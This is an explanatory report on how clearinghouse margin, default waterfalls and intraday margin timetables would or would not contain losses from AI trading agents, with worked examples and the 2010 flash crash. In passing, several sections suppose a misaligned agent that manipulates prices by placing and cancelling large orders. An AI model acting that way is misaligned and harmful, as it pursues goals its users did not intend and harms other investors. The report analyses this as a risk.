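# Can clearinghouse margin and collateral rules contain autonomous AI trading agents?

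## What a clearinghouse does and which losses it is built to absorb

A clearinghouse, or central counterparty (CCP), is a financial institution that stands between the two sides of a trade, becoming the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer. It therefore owes each side its money. Clearinghouses serve the markets in futures, options, swaps and shares. They take collateral, called margin, from the firms that use them. If a trader fails, they divide the losses it cannot pay among those firms.

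Clearinghouse rules were developed for human traders and conventional computer programs. Some orders now come from AI trading agents, which choose and place trades themselves within limits that people set. These agents can malfunction or pursue goals that nobody intended. How far margin and collateral would contain the damage depends first on the kind of damage, because clearinghouse rules cover one kind in great detail and barely address the others.

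The basic design is more than a century old. According to Banque de France's *Central counterparties* (2020), the Caisse de Liquidation in nineteenth-century France put itself between the buyers and sellers of sugar futures, and American markets were copying the idea by 1891. In 1924 the Board of Trade Clearing Corporation made its members responsible for one another's failures. Clearing expanded greatly after the 2008 financial crisis, when Lehman Brothers' bankruptcy showed how little regulators knew about derivatives that banks traded privately. The G20 governments agreed in 2009 to send standardised derivatives through clearinghouses. By October 2019, clearing was compulsory for some derivatives in 21 of the 24 member jurisdictions of the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities.

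### How one contract becomes two

Suppose an insurance company buys a futures contract on a share index from a hedge fund. The contract commits them to settle in three months based on the index's level then. If the index rises, the hedge fund owes the insurer money, and the insurer depends on the fund still being able to pay.

Clearing removes that worry by replacing the contract between the insurer and the hedge fund with two new ones at the same price. The clearinghouse sells to the insurer under one and buys from the hedge fund under the other. Lawyers call this novation. Some clearinghouses, including Eurex Clearing in Germany, use a slightly different method, the open offer, under which the law treats the insurer and the hedge fund as never having had a contract with each other. According to the Banque de France, the practical difference is timing. An open offer guarantees the trade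 from the moment it is made, while novation guarantees it once the clearinghouse receives it. This can matter if the link between the exchange and the clearinghouse fails. It also means that under an open offer the clearinghouse guarantees a faulty program's trade as soon as the order is matched, unless the exchange later cancels the trade.

After the replacement, the clearinghouse has bought exactly as much as it has sold, which regulators call a matched book. At least once a day, it collects cash from the side whose open positions have lost money and passes it to the side that gained. These payments are called variation margin. If the index rises and the hedge fund's position loses $1 million, the fund pays $1 million and the insurer receives it.

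As long as every member pays, the sums coming into a clearinghouse and going out cancel. Cont (2015), in *The end of the waterfall*, concludes that members' market losses affect a clearinghouse only when one or more members default. A 20% fall in share prices costs it nothing if all the losers pay. If one stops paying, the clearinghouse still owes the winners their gains and has nobody to collect from. It therefore also requires initial margin, which is collateral against the loss a position could make while the clearinghouse closes it after a default. The clearinghouse uses a statistical model or a set of scenarios to set an amount that covers most outcomes over a short assumed period.

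### Who answers for whom

Most traders never deal directly with a clearinghouse. It admits only clearing members, typically large dealer banks, which must meet its requirements for capital, operations and risk management. Everyone else is a client. *Clearing Markets and Client Clearing Services* (Gadgil, Paddrik and Lumsdaine, 2026) lists asset managers, hedge funds and smaller dealers as the usual clients. A private individual is often the customer of a broker that is not a member and pays a member to clear its trades. In that case, the clearinghouse demands margin from the member, the member demands it from the broker, and the broker demands it from the individual, with payments passing back through the same intermediaries.

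At each link, the firm nearer the clearinghouse is responsible for the obligations of the firm or person behind it. The legal form differs from place to place. The *Derivatives Clearing Model Comparison* from ISDA, the derivatives industry's trade association, describes two versions used at LCH, a large London clearinghouse. In one, the member trades with LCH in its own name and makes a second, identical trade with the client. In the American version, the member acts as the client's agent but is still responsible for all obligations arising from the client's trades. Either way, the member has to pay the clearinghouse whether or not the client has paid.

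Clients accounted for 73% of the margin at the largest American and European clearinghouses as of January 2025, according to US regulatory data that Gadgil and colleagues cite. Trouble can therefore start outside the membership. During the turmoil in nickel trading on the London Metal Exchange in 2022, concentrated losses among clients put several clearing members in distress and nearly caused defaults. Clients also depend on their clearing members, and most commonly use only one. When Credit Suisse got into trouble after the collapse of its customer Archegos Capital Management, the clients that had relied on it most heavily for clearing reduced their cleared positions relative to other clients.

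An AI trading agent will normally sit at the outer end of this chain, in the account of a fund, a trading firm or an individual. The clearinghouse may be unable to tell that account from others. The Options Clearing Corporation (OCC), which clears listed options in the United States, pools client positions, and its *Clearing Member Default Rules and Procedures* (2025) states that OCC does not link collateral to any particular customer. An agent's losses reach the clearinghouse only after they have used up the client's collateral, whatever else the client can pay, and then the resources of the broker and the clearing member. Those firms have their own money at stake, which gives them a reason to watch the account, but they may not watch it well.

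### The default waterfall

A member defaults when it fails to meet its obligations to the clearinghouse, for example by missing a payment. The clearinghouse then suspends the member and takes over its positions, so the clearinghouse's own book is unmatched until someone else takes them on. Under OCC's general timetable, it declares the suspension, hedges the positions and splits them into portfolios on the first day, then begins selling them through an agent or a private auction on the second. Meanwhile, the clearinghouse keeps paying the members on the winning side. Its loss is the defaulter's missed payments, any further losses from price moves before the sale, and the cost of selling a large position quickly.

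The default waterfall is the fixed order in which different financial resources absorb this loss. In the version Cont describes, the clearinghouse first uses the defaulter's own initial margin. It cannot use the surviving members' initial margin at this stage, because each member's margin covers only losses on that member's positions. It then uses the defaulter's contribution to the default fund, a pool into which all clearing members have paid. Third, it uses its own capital, up to a cap. This capital is known as the clearinghouse's "skin in the game", and it gives its owners a reason to set margin carefully.

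The clearinghouse draws on what the other members have paid into the default fund only after the earlier layers are used up. From this point the loss falls on firms that did not cause it. If the fund runs out, the clearinghouse can call on the surviving members for more, usually up to a limit. OCC can demand up to an additional 200% of each member's required contribution during a "cooling-off period" of at least 15 days. Unlike the earlier layers, this money is not yet held by the clearinghouse and has to come from banks and brokers that are probably facing the same market crisis.

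A clearinghouse that would otherwise fail can take measures beyond the calls. It can keep collecting variation margin in full from members whose positions are losing while paying only part of it to members whose positions are gaining, who in effect give up some of their profit. If nobody will take over the defaulter's remaining positions, the clearinghouse can also cancel the contracts on the other side of them, a step known as a tear-up, which returns it to a matched book. A member that used a canceled contract to hedge another risk then has to replace the hedge, quite possibly at a much worse price. OCC can tear up contracts only after it has attempted at least one auction and determined that it may not have the resources to meet its obligations.

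If this also fails, public authorities step in. In Britain, the Bank of England's *Central counterparty resolution execution and resolvability outcomes* (2026) lists the central bank's powers over a failing clearinghouse, which include making cash calls on members, reducing variation margin payments and terminating contracts. The Bank may use these powers before the clearinghouse has taken every step in its own rules, if carrying on would threaten financial stability.

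The waterfall covers members' defaults and little else. A clearinghouse can also lose money through a cyberattack, a lawsuit or a bad investment. Its own capital has to absorb most of these losses, although clearinghouses have arrangements to pass some, such as investment losses, on to their members.

### One default, layer by layer

In a hypothetical example, a clearinghouse has ten members, each of which has paid $20 million into its $200 million default fund. The clearinghouse has also set aside $10 million of its own capital. Member A clears for a hedge fund whose AI trading agent has sold a very large number of index futures. Member A has posted $200 million of initial margin against the position.

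The index jumps, and the hedge fund cannot pay its variation margin. Member A pays on the fund's behalf until it too runs out of cash and defaults. By the time the clearinghouse has auctioned the position, the loss is $650 million.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount | Loss still uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial margin on the position | The hedge fund and Member A | $200 million | $450 million |
| Member A's default fund contribution | Member A | $20 million | $430 million |
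| Skin in the game | The clearinghouse's owners | $10 million | $420 million |
| Other default fund contributions | Nine surviving members, $20 million each | $180 million | $240 million |
| Further calls, capped here at 100% of contributions | The same nine members, $20 million each | $180 million | $60 million |
| Reduced payouts on gains | Members whose positions gained | $60 million | None |

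For the last step, suppose the clearinghouse owes $240 million to the members whose positions gained. It pays them $180 million, or 75 cents on the dollar, and keeps the other $60 million. It tears up no contracts because the auction found buyers for the whole position.

The example uses an extreme loss, more than three times the defaulter's margin, so that every layer is used. Initial margin would have covered all of a $190 million loss. At $650 million, the surviving members pay $360 million through the default fund and the further calls, and the owners of the clearinghouse pay $10 million. These proportions depend on the invented inputs, but it is realistic that other users of the clearinghouse carry most of the loss beyond the first two layers.

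This sequence does not depend on why the agent sold the futures. The table would be the same if the cause were a programming error, a misread news story or a reckless human trader.

### The order differs between clearinghouses

The order of the layers varies between clearinghouses. Eurex's *Default waterfall* describes using a first slice of the clearinghouse's own capital before the surviving members' contributions, and a second slice alongside them. When Eurex calls on members for more money, it also adds more of its own. Its remaining equity comes next, and its parent company, Deutsche Börse, has promised in writing to provide funding so that Eurex can meet its obligations.

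OCC has changed the order in which it uses funds to cover losses. Its 2016 rules called for using surviving members' deposits before its own retained earnings. Its 2025 rules call for using its own prefunded money before those deposits, and some of its executives' unvested deferred pay alongside them.

These differences matter because those who absorb losses early have the most reason to prevent a default. Lewis and McPartland, in *One for my baby (and one more for the road)*, argue that a for-profit clearinghouse should contribute capital twice, directly before and directly after the members' prefunded money. They also think that too small a contribution gives the clearinghouse no real incentive, while too large a one distorts the members' incentives.

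### Cover 1 and Cover 2

International standards set a minimum for the money a clearinghouse must have in place before a default, not counting what it might call for from its members later. Under Cover 1, it must have enough to survive the default of the one member that would cause it the largest loss in extreme but plausible market conditions. Cover 2 applies the same test to the two members that would cause the largest combined loss. Cont recounts that after several members failed in 2008, standard-setters raised the requirement to Cover 2 for clearinghouses whose failure would endanger the wider financial system.

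Both tests count only the loss left after the defaulter's own margin is used, so the biggest member would not necessarily do the most damage. A firm with a huge position may have deposited enough margin to cover almost all of its loss. Cont is more concerned about members whose large bought and sold positions roughly balance. Their margin is low because the positions appear to offset each other, but the clearinghouse would still have to pay to unwind both sides.

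Suppose the ten-member clearinghouse's stress tests find that the three largest losses above margin would be $110 million, $80 million and $60 million, each at a different member. Cover 1 then requires $110 million and Cover 2 requires $190 million, so a default fund of $200 million meets both. The European Union's clearing regulation uses the larger of the biggest loss or the second and third combined, which here comes to $140 million. Member A's default left a loss of $450 million above its margin. That single default overwhelmed a fund that met Cover 2, because the loss lay far outside the scenarios the clearinghouse had tested. The protection these standards provide therefore depends on which scenarios are judged plausible as well as on how many defaults the fund must cover.

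Clearinghouses repeat this exercise often. OCC sizes its fund every month to the two groups of affiliated members that would cause the largest combined exposure under its stress scenarios, according to a 2025 Federal Register notice. The British rules also refer to the two members to which the clearinghouse has the largest exposure, according to the UK government's *CCP Resolution Regime Code of Practice*. The Bank of England's most recent test of British clearinghouses, the *2025 CCP Stress Test*, found that they could absorb the simultaneous default of multiple members in an extreme global slowdown. Whether such a standard suits many AI agents failing at once is a separate question.

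### Markets without a clearinghouse

All of this protection applies only in cleared markets. Central clearing is now normal for exchange-traded futures and options, shares in the large markets, and standardised swaps. ISDA's *Key Trends in the Size and Composition of OTC Derivatives Markets* (2026) reports that 78.8% of outstanding interest rate derivatives were cleared at the end of 2025, as were 70.2% of credit default swaps, which are contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. These figures somewhat overstate the extent of clearing, because clearing turns one contract into two and so the same trade can be counted twice. After adjusting for this, ISDA estimates that the rates were at least 64.9% and 54.0%.

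When derivatives are traded outside a clearinghouse, the two sides often exchange collateral. The leading firms held $1.6 trillion of it at the end of 2025. If one side defaults and its collateral doesn't cover the loss, the other side bears the rest, because there is no default fund or group of members to share it.

Currencies are the largest gap in clearinghouse coverage. Investment Executive (2025), citing a Bank for International Settlements survey, reported that currency trading reached $9.6 trillion a day in April 2025. That figure includes currency derivatives as well as spot trades, which are purchases for near-immediate delivery. Some clearinghouses accept spot currency trades, but most of these trades settle without one. Individuals who speculate on currencies usually have a contract with the broker itself.

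Decentralised crypto exchanges have no clearinghouse either. A program on a blockchain typically holds the collateral of traders who borrow or use derivatives there, and it sells their positions automatically when the collateral runs low. No clearing member has to cover a trader's shortfall. Some crypto futures trade on regulated futures exchanges and so go through ordinary clearinghouses. Two AI trading agents may follow the same strategy, one buying bitcoin futures on a regulated exchange and the other trading on a decentralised platform, but different people will bear the loss if the collateral is not enough.

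### Trading algorithms and AI trading agents

Computers have placed orders in financial markets for decades, and most of the well-documented failures involve programs much simpler than current AI. In this report, a trading algorithm is a program that places orders by rules its developers fixed in advance. For example, it might buy 500 shares of a company every five minutes until it holds 20,000. An AI trading agent decides for itself what to trade, and is usually built on a large language model or on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error towards a reward). Within a spending limit set by its user, it might read the morning's news, conclude that airline shares will fall, choose how many to sell short and send the order.

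The boundary is not perfectly sharp, because many trading firms use machine learning to predict prices but fixed rules to place the orders. Containing damage depends on how much of the decision the system makes without a person or a fixed rule in between, because that determines how well anyone can predict its orders.

Either sort of system can malfunction, meaning it fails to work as built. For example, an agent might read a price in pence as pounds and so buy a hundred times too few or too many shares. A system is misaligned if it competently pursues a goal that its developers or users did not intend. For example, an agent told to maximise its monthly profit might learn to make money by placing large orders and cancelling them to move prices.

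### Three kinds of damage

When an AI trading agent goes wrong, the damage can take three forms, and the waterfall is designed for only one of them.

A clearinghouse is built to absorb losses from unpaid debt. If an AI agent's trades lose more than its owner can pay, and the broker or clearing member cannot pay either, someone on the other side of the market is still owed money. Initial margin, the default fund and the layers after them exist to make sure that person gets paid. How well this protection works depends on whether the clearinghouse collected enough collateral, and whether it did so in time.

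A clearinghouse does not absorb the losses an agent causes its own firm or client, as long as margin calls are paid. If an agent loses $40 million of a fund's $100 million in one morning and the fund meets every margin call, the clearinghouse is operating normally. It collects variation margin from the fund, passes it to the winners, and does not draw on the default waterfall. Initial margin gives the fund some indirect protection, because a fund can only carry positions for which it can post collateral. It protects much less against loss at execution, meaning money lost at the moment of a trade because the price is far from the market value. An agent that buys at $50 what everyone else is selling at $40 has lost $10 before the clearinghouse calculates any margin on the position.

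The third form is harm to others through prices. A burst of orders from one agent can push a price far from its usual level for minutes or hours. Investors who sell in that interval receive too little, and traders elsewhere may face margin calls on positions that were sound the day before. These people may never have traded with the agent's firm, and they have no claim on its margin because it owes them nothing under any contract. If a misaligned agent successfully moves prices with orders it means to cancel, its positions gain value and the clearinghouse pays it variation margin.

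One form of damage can lead to another. A firm that can pay for its agent's losses may be unable to a few hours later, and from then on its losses are unpaid debts. A distorted price can also bankrupt a trader who had no connection with the agent. If that trader's clearing member then defaults too, the waterfall will cover what the member owes, but it will not compensate the investors who sold at the distorted price.

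## How margin is calculated and how soon it is collected

Initial margin helps a clearinghouse only if it is large enough and arrives before the member defaults. Clearinghouses do a great deal of statistical work to set the amount. But they collect payments hours apart, and an automated trader can build a large position in minutes.

### The basic formula

A simple version of the calculation multiplies four numbers:

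Initial margin = position value × daily volatility × confidence multiplier × √(margin period of risk in days)

Daily volatility is the standard deviation of the daily percentage change in price, roughly the size of an ordinary day's move. The confidence multiplier depends on how often the clearinghouse will accept a loss larger than the margin. If price changes follow a normal distribution, a loss exceeds 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time, so 99% confidence means a multiplier of 2.33. The margin period of risk is the time the clearinghouse assumes it needs to close a defaulter's positions. The formula uses the square root of this period because price moves on separate days partly cancel out, so two days have about 1.41 times the volatility of one rather than twice as much.

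For $100 million of share index futures with 1% daily volatility, 99% confidence and a two-day period, the formula gives:

$100 million × 0.01 × 2.33 × 1.41 = about $3.3 million

With a five-day period, the margin would be $5.2 million. If daily volatility doubled to 2%, the two-day margin would double to $6.6 million. The clearinghouse chooses the period and the confidence level and seldom changes them, but volatility can double within days, so margin rises when markets are in trouble.

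The formula also assumes that the clearinghouse can sell the position at the going price, and that extreme moves are as rare as the normal distribution implies. With daily volatility of 1%, a one-day fall of 5% should happen less than once in three million days. Share indices have fallen that far many times, though usually when volatility was already well above 1%.

### What clearinghouses' own models add

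The $3.3 million is an estimate of value-at-risk, the loss that a position should exceed only 1% of the time. Value-at-risk doesn't measure how large the losses in that 1% are. Expected shortfall is the average of those losses, and for the same futures under the normal distribution it is about $3.8 million. The two measures can differ much more for a portfolio that usually makes small gains and occasionally suffers a huge loss, such as one that has sold options.

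Historical simulation uses past price changes instead of assuming a normal distribution. The clearinghouse applies each change to the member's current portfolio and ranks the resulting losses. With 1,000 past two-day changes, the 99% value-at-risk is the tenth-largest loss, say $4.2 million, and the expected shortfall is the average of the ten largest, say $6 million. The method works well for portfolios of many contracts because it uses price changes that occurred together. Its weakness is that margin depends on the past period chosen, and a calm period produces low margin. The 2018 default at Nasdaq Clearing, discussed in its own section below, involved a position whose risk the model had understated.

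Many futures clearinghouses have long used a scenario method called SPAN. It revalues a portfolio under a fixed set of price and volatility changes and bases margin on the worst result.

Clearinghouses then add charges for risks that the main model handles badly. The National Securities Clearing Corporation (NSCC) clears almost all trades between brokers in American shares. It assumes that closing a defaulter's portfolio would take three days, and it charges extra for large holdings of similar securities, because selling them quickly would push down their price. For securities whose volatility is hard to analyse statistically, it charges a flat rate of at least 10% of the holding's value, according to NSCC (2022).

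NSCC also tests the results every day. According to the SEC, the American securities regulator, NSCC simulates the sale of each member's portfolio and checks whether the member's deposit would have covered the loss. This can reveal a model that sets margin too low for the positions members hold, but it helps much less with a loss that came from the price of a trade.

### Why margin does not cover a loss at execution

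All these methods start from the positions a member holds and what they are worth now. The price the member paid does not affect the initial margin calculation.

Suppose an AI trading agent misreads a price and buys index futures worth $100 million for $105 million. As soon as the trade is matched, the sellers are $5 million better off and the agent's side owes the clearinghouse that amount. Initial margin on the position is $3.3 million, the same as for a buyer who paid $100 million.

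The firm owes the $5 million as variation margin, which the clearinghouse will collect at its next settlement. Until then, the clearinghouse has taken no collateral against that debt, although the firm may have spare collateral on deposit. If the firm defaults at once and the market doesn't move, even the full $3.3 million of initial margin would leave $1.7 million unpaid. The clearinghouse may not have collected that initial margin either, because the position is new. It would have needed $8.3 million to protect itself against both the debt and a further fall in the price while it sold the futures.

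An agent can also lose a great deal without holding a large position. If it buys $10 million of futures at 5% above the market price, sells them at the market price, and does this 20 times, it loses $500,000 each time and $10 million in total. Its initial margin requirement falls to zero after each sale because it no longer holds a position.

Even the variation margin calculation can miss the loss for a while. An agent that buys fast enough may push up the market price. If the clearinghouse values the position while the price is still 5% too high, the agent appears to have paid a fair price and owes nothing. It owes money once the price falls back, which may be after that day's collection. An exchange can sometimes remove the debt by cancelling trades at obviously wrong prices, but only if the trades qualify under its rules and it acts before the clearinghouse settles.

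### The daily timetable

CME Clearing, which clears futures and options for the exchanges of CME Group in Chicago, runs two regular cycles a day and collects both variation margin and initial margin in each. CME Clearing's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023) put the daytime snapshot of members' positions at about 10:45 a.m. Chicago time, and CME Group (2026) moved it to about 10:30 a.m. from 30 March 2026. CME Group's *Settlement* gives the rest of the timetable. After the daytime snapshot, members can generally see what they owe between 11:30 a.m. and 1:00 p.m., CME instructs the banks at 12:30 p.m., and the banks confirm the payments at 1:30 p.m. For the end-of-day cycle, the figures come out between 10:00 p.m. and midnight, and the banks confirm members' payments at 7:30 a.m. the next day.

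According to its published timetable, NSCC starts calculating margin at 2:00 a.m. New York time, issues reports at 3:00 a.m. and requires payment by 10:00 a.m. From 6:00 a.m. it also recalculates its exposure to each member every 15 minutes. It may then demand more margin, which the member normally has an hour to pay.

Cboe Clear US, a smaller American clearinghouse, has a midday cycle much like CME's.

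| Clearinghouse | Daytime calculation | When members pay |
|---|---|---|
| CME Clearing | Once, on positions at about 10:30 a.m. Chicago time | By about 1:30 p.m. |
| Cboe Clear US | Once, at noon Chicago time | By 2:00 p.m. |
| NSCC | Every 15 minutes from 6:00 a.m. New York time | Normally within an hour, if NSCC makes a call |

Practice elsewhere varies even more. CPMI, an international committee of central banks, and IOSCO, its counterpart for securities regulators, surveyed 28 clearinghouses around the world for *Streamlining variation margin in centrally cleared markets* (2025). Of these, 68% made at least one scheduled call during the day, and some made as many as five. Members had between ten minutes and two and a half hours to pay, and most clearinghouses allowed at least an hour. Nearly all could also make unscheduled calls, but some had never done so while others did it every day.

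Suppose a faulty agent buys $1 million of futures every second. Its position passes $100 million in under two minutes. If it starts at 10:31 a.m. Chicago time, it has just missed CME's snapshot, and the next regular payment is due 21 hours later. On a Friday, the wait is 69 hours. CME's crypto futures have traded through the weekend since May 2026, but CME does not clear weekend trades until the next business day, according to CME Group's *Cryptocurrency Futures and Options Migration to 24-7 Trading*.

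Clearinghouses can see a new position long before they collect margin on it. CME monitors positions and exposures in real time and can run an extra margin cycle whenever it chooses, but it gives priority to predictable cycles and reserves extra ones for when market conditions or price moves make them necessary. A runaway agent at one firm in an otherwise calm market might not seem to justify an extra cycle, at least at first. An extra call also takes time to pay, because the money has to move between banks during their payment hours.

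NSCC's 15-minute checks are faster, but an agent buying $1 million of shares a second could still add $900 million between two of them. A check also does not automatically lead to a margin call. According to the SEC's approval order for NSCC's current rules (2025), NSCC generally considers a charge for price changes when a member's loss since the last collection reaches 80% of the volatility part of its morning margin. For a change in the riskiness of the member's positions, the threshold is generally 100% of that part, and the charge must also exceed $250,000.

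These percentages make a large firm's agent harder to catch than a small firm's. If the volatility part of a member's margin was $50 million that morning, a $5 million loss at execution is 10% of it, far below the $40 million trigger. The same loss would exceed the trigger for a member that started with $5 million. This makes sense for a clearinghouse worried about default, since the larger firm can probably pay, but it makes the first margin call a poor way to detect a fault at a large firm.

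When a member passes a trigger, NSCC's staff investigate and, if they recommend collecting margin, refer the decision to more senior staff. NSCC may decide against a call if it expects trades later in the day to offset the position, or if the member submitted trades by mistake and is correcting them. These exceptions are sensible, but either could delay a call when an agent malfunctions. Staff might mistake the agent's purchases for ordinary trading that later sales would offset, or the agent's firm might believe it could reverse them.

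The delay can be even longer for the agent's owner. Commenters told CPMI-IOSCO that most clearing members do not pass daytime calls on to their clients, and collect from them later. A fund whose agent went wrong at 9:00 a.m. could therefore receive no margin call until the next day, unless its broker or clearing member watches the account more closely than the clearinghouse requires.

### Rules on margin during the day

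In October 2024 the SEC tightened its requirements for the clearinghouses it supervises, which clear American shares, listed options and Treasury securities. The SEC's *Covered Clearing Agency Resilience and Recovery and Orderly Wind-Down Plans* (2024) requires them to monitor their exposure to members during the day "on an ongoing basis". They must be able to call for margin as often as circumstances warrant, including when a member passes a risk threshold or markets become unusually volatile. A clearinghouse that decides against a call its procedures provide for must record the decision. Clearinghouses also need a fallback for when prices or other important data are missing or unreliable.

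The industry disagreed about how strict the rule should be. ISDA and FIA, the futures industry's trade association, wanted every clearinghouse to check its exposures at least every 15 minutes. The SEC refused to set a minimum frequency. It reasoned that clearinghouses in markets with heavy intraday trading, such as Treasury securities, may need to check more often than others, and that some margin models already allow for changes during the day.

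SIFMA, which represents securities firms and asset managers, wanted margin calls to come at the same time every afternoon. It argued that unpredictable calls force funds to keep more money in low-yielding assets that they can sell immediately. The SEC agreed that schedules help firms plan but would not limit clearinghouses to scheduled calls. If the only call came at noon, a dangerous position built at 1:00 p.m. would remain uncovered overnight. The SEC has the stronger argument in the case of a runaway agent, although the funds' costs are real.

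The rule took effect in January 2025. According to the SEC's *Improving Central Clearing Risk Management and Resilience* (2024), clearinghouses had 390 days from the rule's publication on 18 November 2024 to bring their own changes into force. The requirements have therefore applied in full since mid-December 2025.

The practical change at NSCC was modest because it was already checking exposures every 15 minutes. The most relevant addition for AI agents is probably a power to lower the triggers for an individual member because of its financial or operational capabilities. In principle, NSCC could use this power against a firm with weak controls over its automated trading, but only if it knew the controls were weak.

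Futures fall under a different regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The CFTC's *Section 39.14* requires a clearinghouse to settle with each member at least once every business day and to be able to do so during the day. CME's two daily cycles exceed that minimum. Neither American regulator sets a maximum time between a trade and the payment of margin on it.

The main international work addresses a different problem, which is that many firms struggled to predict what they would owe when margin requirements jumped in the Covid-19 turmoil of March 2020. *Transparency and responsiveness of initial margin in centrally cleared markets* (2025), published by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, CPMI and IOSCO, makes ten proposals in response. The first eight would have clearinghouses give members tools for estimating margin under stress, explain their models and settings,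 publish a standard measure of how sharply margin responds to market changes, and control how staff override the model. The last two would have clearing members explain to clients how they calculate margin, and tell clearinghouses and regulators about the exposures and cash needs that arise from belonging to several clearinghouses.

The tenth proposal matters most for automated trading. An agent may trade shares, options and futures through one bank, and each clearinghouse ordinarily sees only the trades it clears. Positions that look manageable to each of three clearinghouses may together be too large for the bank, which has to meet all three margin calls on the same day.

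That proposal has made the least progress. In May 2026, CPMI-IOSCO (2026) began a consultation on adding the first eight to existing guidance and disclosure standards. Comments closed on 30 June, and the two committees do not appear to have published a final version by early December. The amendments would clarify existing standards without creating new ones. FIA (2026) supported them. ISDA (2026) wanted the estimating tools to replay a crisis day by day, because the margin due on the fifth day depends on the previous four. CCP Global (2026), which represents clearinghouses, objected that regulators were moving ahead with the proposals for clearinghouses and leaving out the two for clearing members. CCP Global has an interest in sharing the burden, but its objection is reasonable because no existing standards specifically cover what clearing members disclose about margin.

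CPMI-IOSCO's separate work on variation margin addresses timing more directly. It recommends scheduling more daytime calls where they make sense and giving members enough time to pay each one. Commenters noted that these aims conflict, because more calls in a day leave less time to pay each one. The recommendations are non-binding examples of good practice.

### Margin as a limit on leverage

Margin can also prevent damage by limiting how large a position a trader can afford. At $3.3 million of margin per $100 million of index futures, a fund with $10 million can hold about $300 million of futures. If its agent tries to hold $1 billion, the fund would need $33 million. The limit applies to both malfunctioning and misaligned agents, and enforcing it doesn't require understanding why the agent is seeking the position.

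Margin also affects how carefully the owner behaves. Suppose a fund can take a $100 million position that is equally likely to gain or lose $5 million, and its creditors can claim only the money it has deposited. The position earns nothing on average, but with $1 million deposited, the fund would gain $5 million or lose only $1 million, an average gain of $2 million at its creditors' expense. A deposit of $3.3 million cuts that average gain to $850,000, and a deposit of $5 million removes it. An owner with more to lose has more reason to test an agent before giving it an account, and to stop it early.

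This incentive works on the owner, but the agent has no money of its own. Whether it tries to avoid losses for its owner depends on how its developers trained and instructed it. An agent told to maximise monthly profit might always hold the largest position the margin requirement allows. In a calm market with 0.5% daily volatility, the same $10 million supports about $600 million of futures.

Margin also does little to restrain an agent whose owner is rich. A trading firm with $500 million of free cash could fund roughly $15 billion of index futures under the basic formula, before any extra charge for size. Its agent could lose tens of millions of dollars and move prices badly without coming near that limit. The agent that repeatedly buys high and sells low would reach the limit only after its losses had used up the firm's cash.

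The limit also has to apply before the trade. Brokers that serve individuals often check that an account has enough collateral before they accept an order, so margin limits what an agent can do. Larger clients frequently trade first and receive the margin calculation afterwards, so the only limits on their orders before a trade are those their broker or clearing member has set separately.

Suppose the fund with $10 million is such a client and its limits are set far too high. At $1 million a second, its agent needs less than 17 minutes to build the $1 billion position. If the price then falls by 2%, the fund has lost $20 million, twice its capital, and the clearing member must cover the other $10 million. The $33 million margin requirement would have prevented the trade if somebody had applied it in time, but the margin call doesn't come until that afternoon or the next morning, and the fund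 cannot pay it.

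## The flash crash of 6 May 2010: damage done through prices

A trader that can pay everything its clearinghouse requires can still harm others by moving prices. The best-documented example is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share indices fell by 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The SEC and the CFTC investigated the crash together and published their *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) twelve days later. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) includes an edited version of the summary of their final report. The final report centres on an ordinary trading algorithm with a few fixed settings.

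### How the price fell

Markets had begun the day badly because of the European debt crisis, and by 2:30 p.m. New York time the Dow Jones index was down about 2.5%. Many buyers had also left the market for the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index that trades on CME. Each E-mini is worth $50 times the index, or roughly $55,000 that afternoon. Waiting buy orders for these contracts had fallen from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion by mid-afternoon.

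At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. The regulators did not name the company, but MarketWatch noted that many people blamed Waddell & Reed, an asset manager. The company used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time, and it sold all 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes. When the company had sold on this scale before, it combined manual trading with programs that considered price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

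The 9% rule could make the program sell faster even when the market was less able to absorb the contracts. Suppose 20,000 contracts trade in one minute, so the program sells 1,800 in the next. If short-term traders then pass the same contracts among themselves and volume rises to 60,000, the program sells 5,400, although no new investors have arrived to buy them.

Many of the first buyers on 6 May were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within seconds and rarely hold a large position. They accumulated about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them from 2:41 through 2:44 p.m. while the fund company's program was still selling. The E-mini fell about 3% in those four minutes. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold equivalent shares at the same time, which pushed share prices down too.

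In about 15 seconds starting at 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, nearly half of all trading, but added only about 200 to their holdings. Waiting buy orders fell to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7% to 1,056.

At 2:45:28 p.m., CME's system paused E-mini trading for five seconds. This safeguard starts when the next trades would set off a chain of automatic sell orders and push the price outside a six-point range. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the system matched none of them until an auction reopened the market. More buyers appeared, and the price began to recover. The fund company's program kept selling until about 2:51. It sold about 35,000 contracts during the fall and the other 40,000 or so after the pause, as prices rose rapidly.

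### How the fall reached individual shares

The worst share prices came after the E-mini had started to recover. Many firms that normally quote prices in individual shares had programs that automatically paused trading after a sharp move so that staff could check the data. Some of these firms resumed with less generous prices, and a significant number withdrew altogether.

Ordinary investors' stop-loss orders, which tell a broker to sell if a price falls to a set level, reached a market with few buyers. Some executed at stub quotes, prices as low as one cent that market makers posted only because a rule required them to always quote. In other trades, buyers paid as much as $100,000 a share.

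Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., about 2 billion shares worth more than $56 billion were traded. More than 20,000 trades, in over 300 shares and exchange-traded funds, were made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. The exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, cancelled these trades after the market closed. The main indices finished the day down about 3%.

### The dispute over the cause

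The final report says that the sell program started the crash and that a shortage of buyers made prices fall so far. CME Group (2010) objected to the emphasis on the program, calling the sales a genuine hedge and pointing out that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program was running.

CME had an interest in defending its market. Its percentages also understate the program's importance, because much of the volume came from high-frequency traders reselling the same contracts. It is better to compare the program with investors who meant to keep their positions. Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., the buyers among them bought about 50,000 contracts net, while the sellers sold more than 80,000. The program accounted for about 35,000 of those sales. But it sold even faster during the recovery, so the fall also depended on a shortage of buyers.

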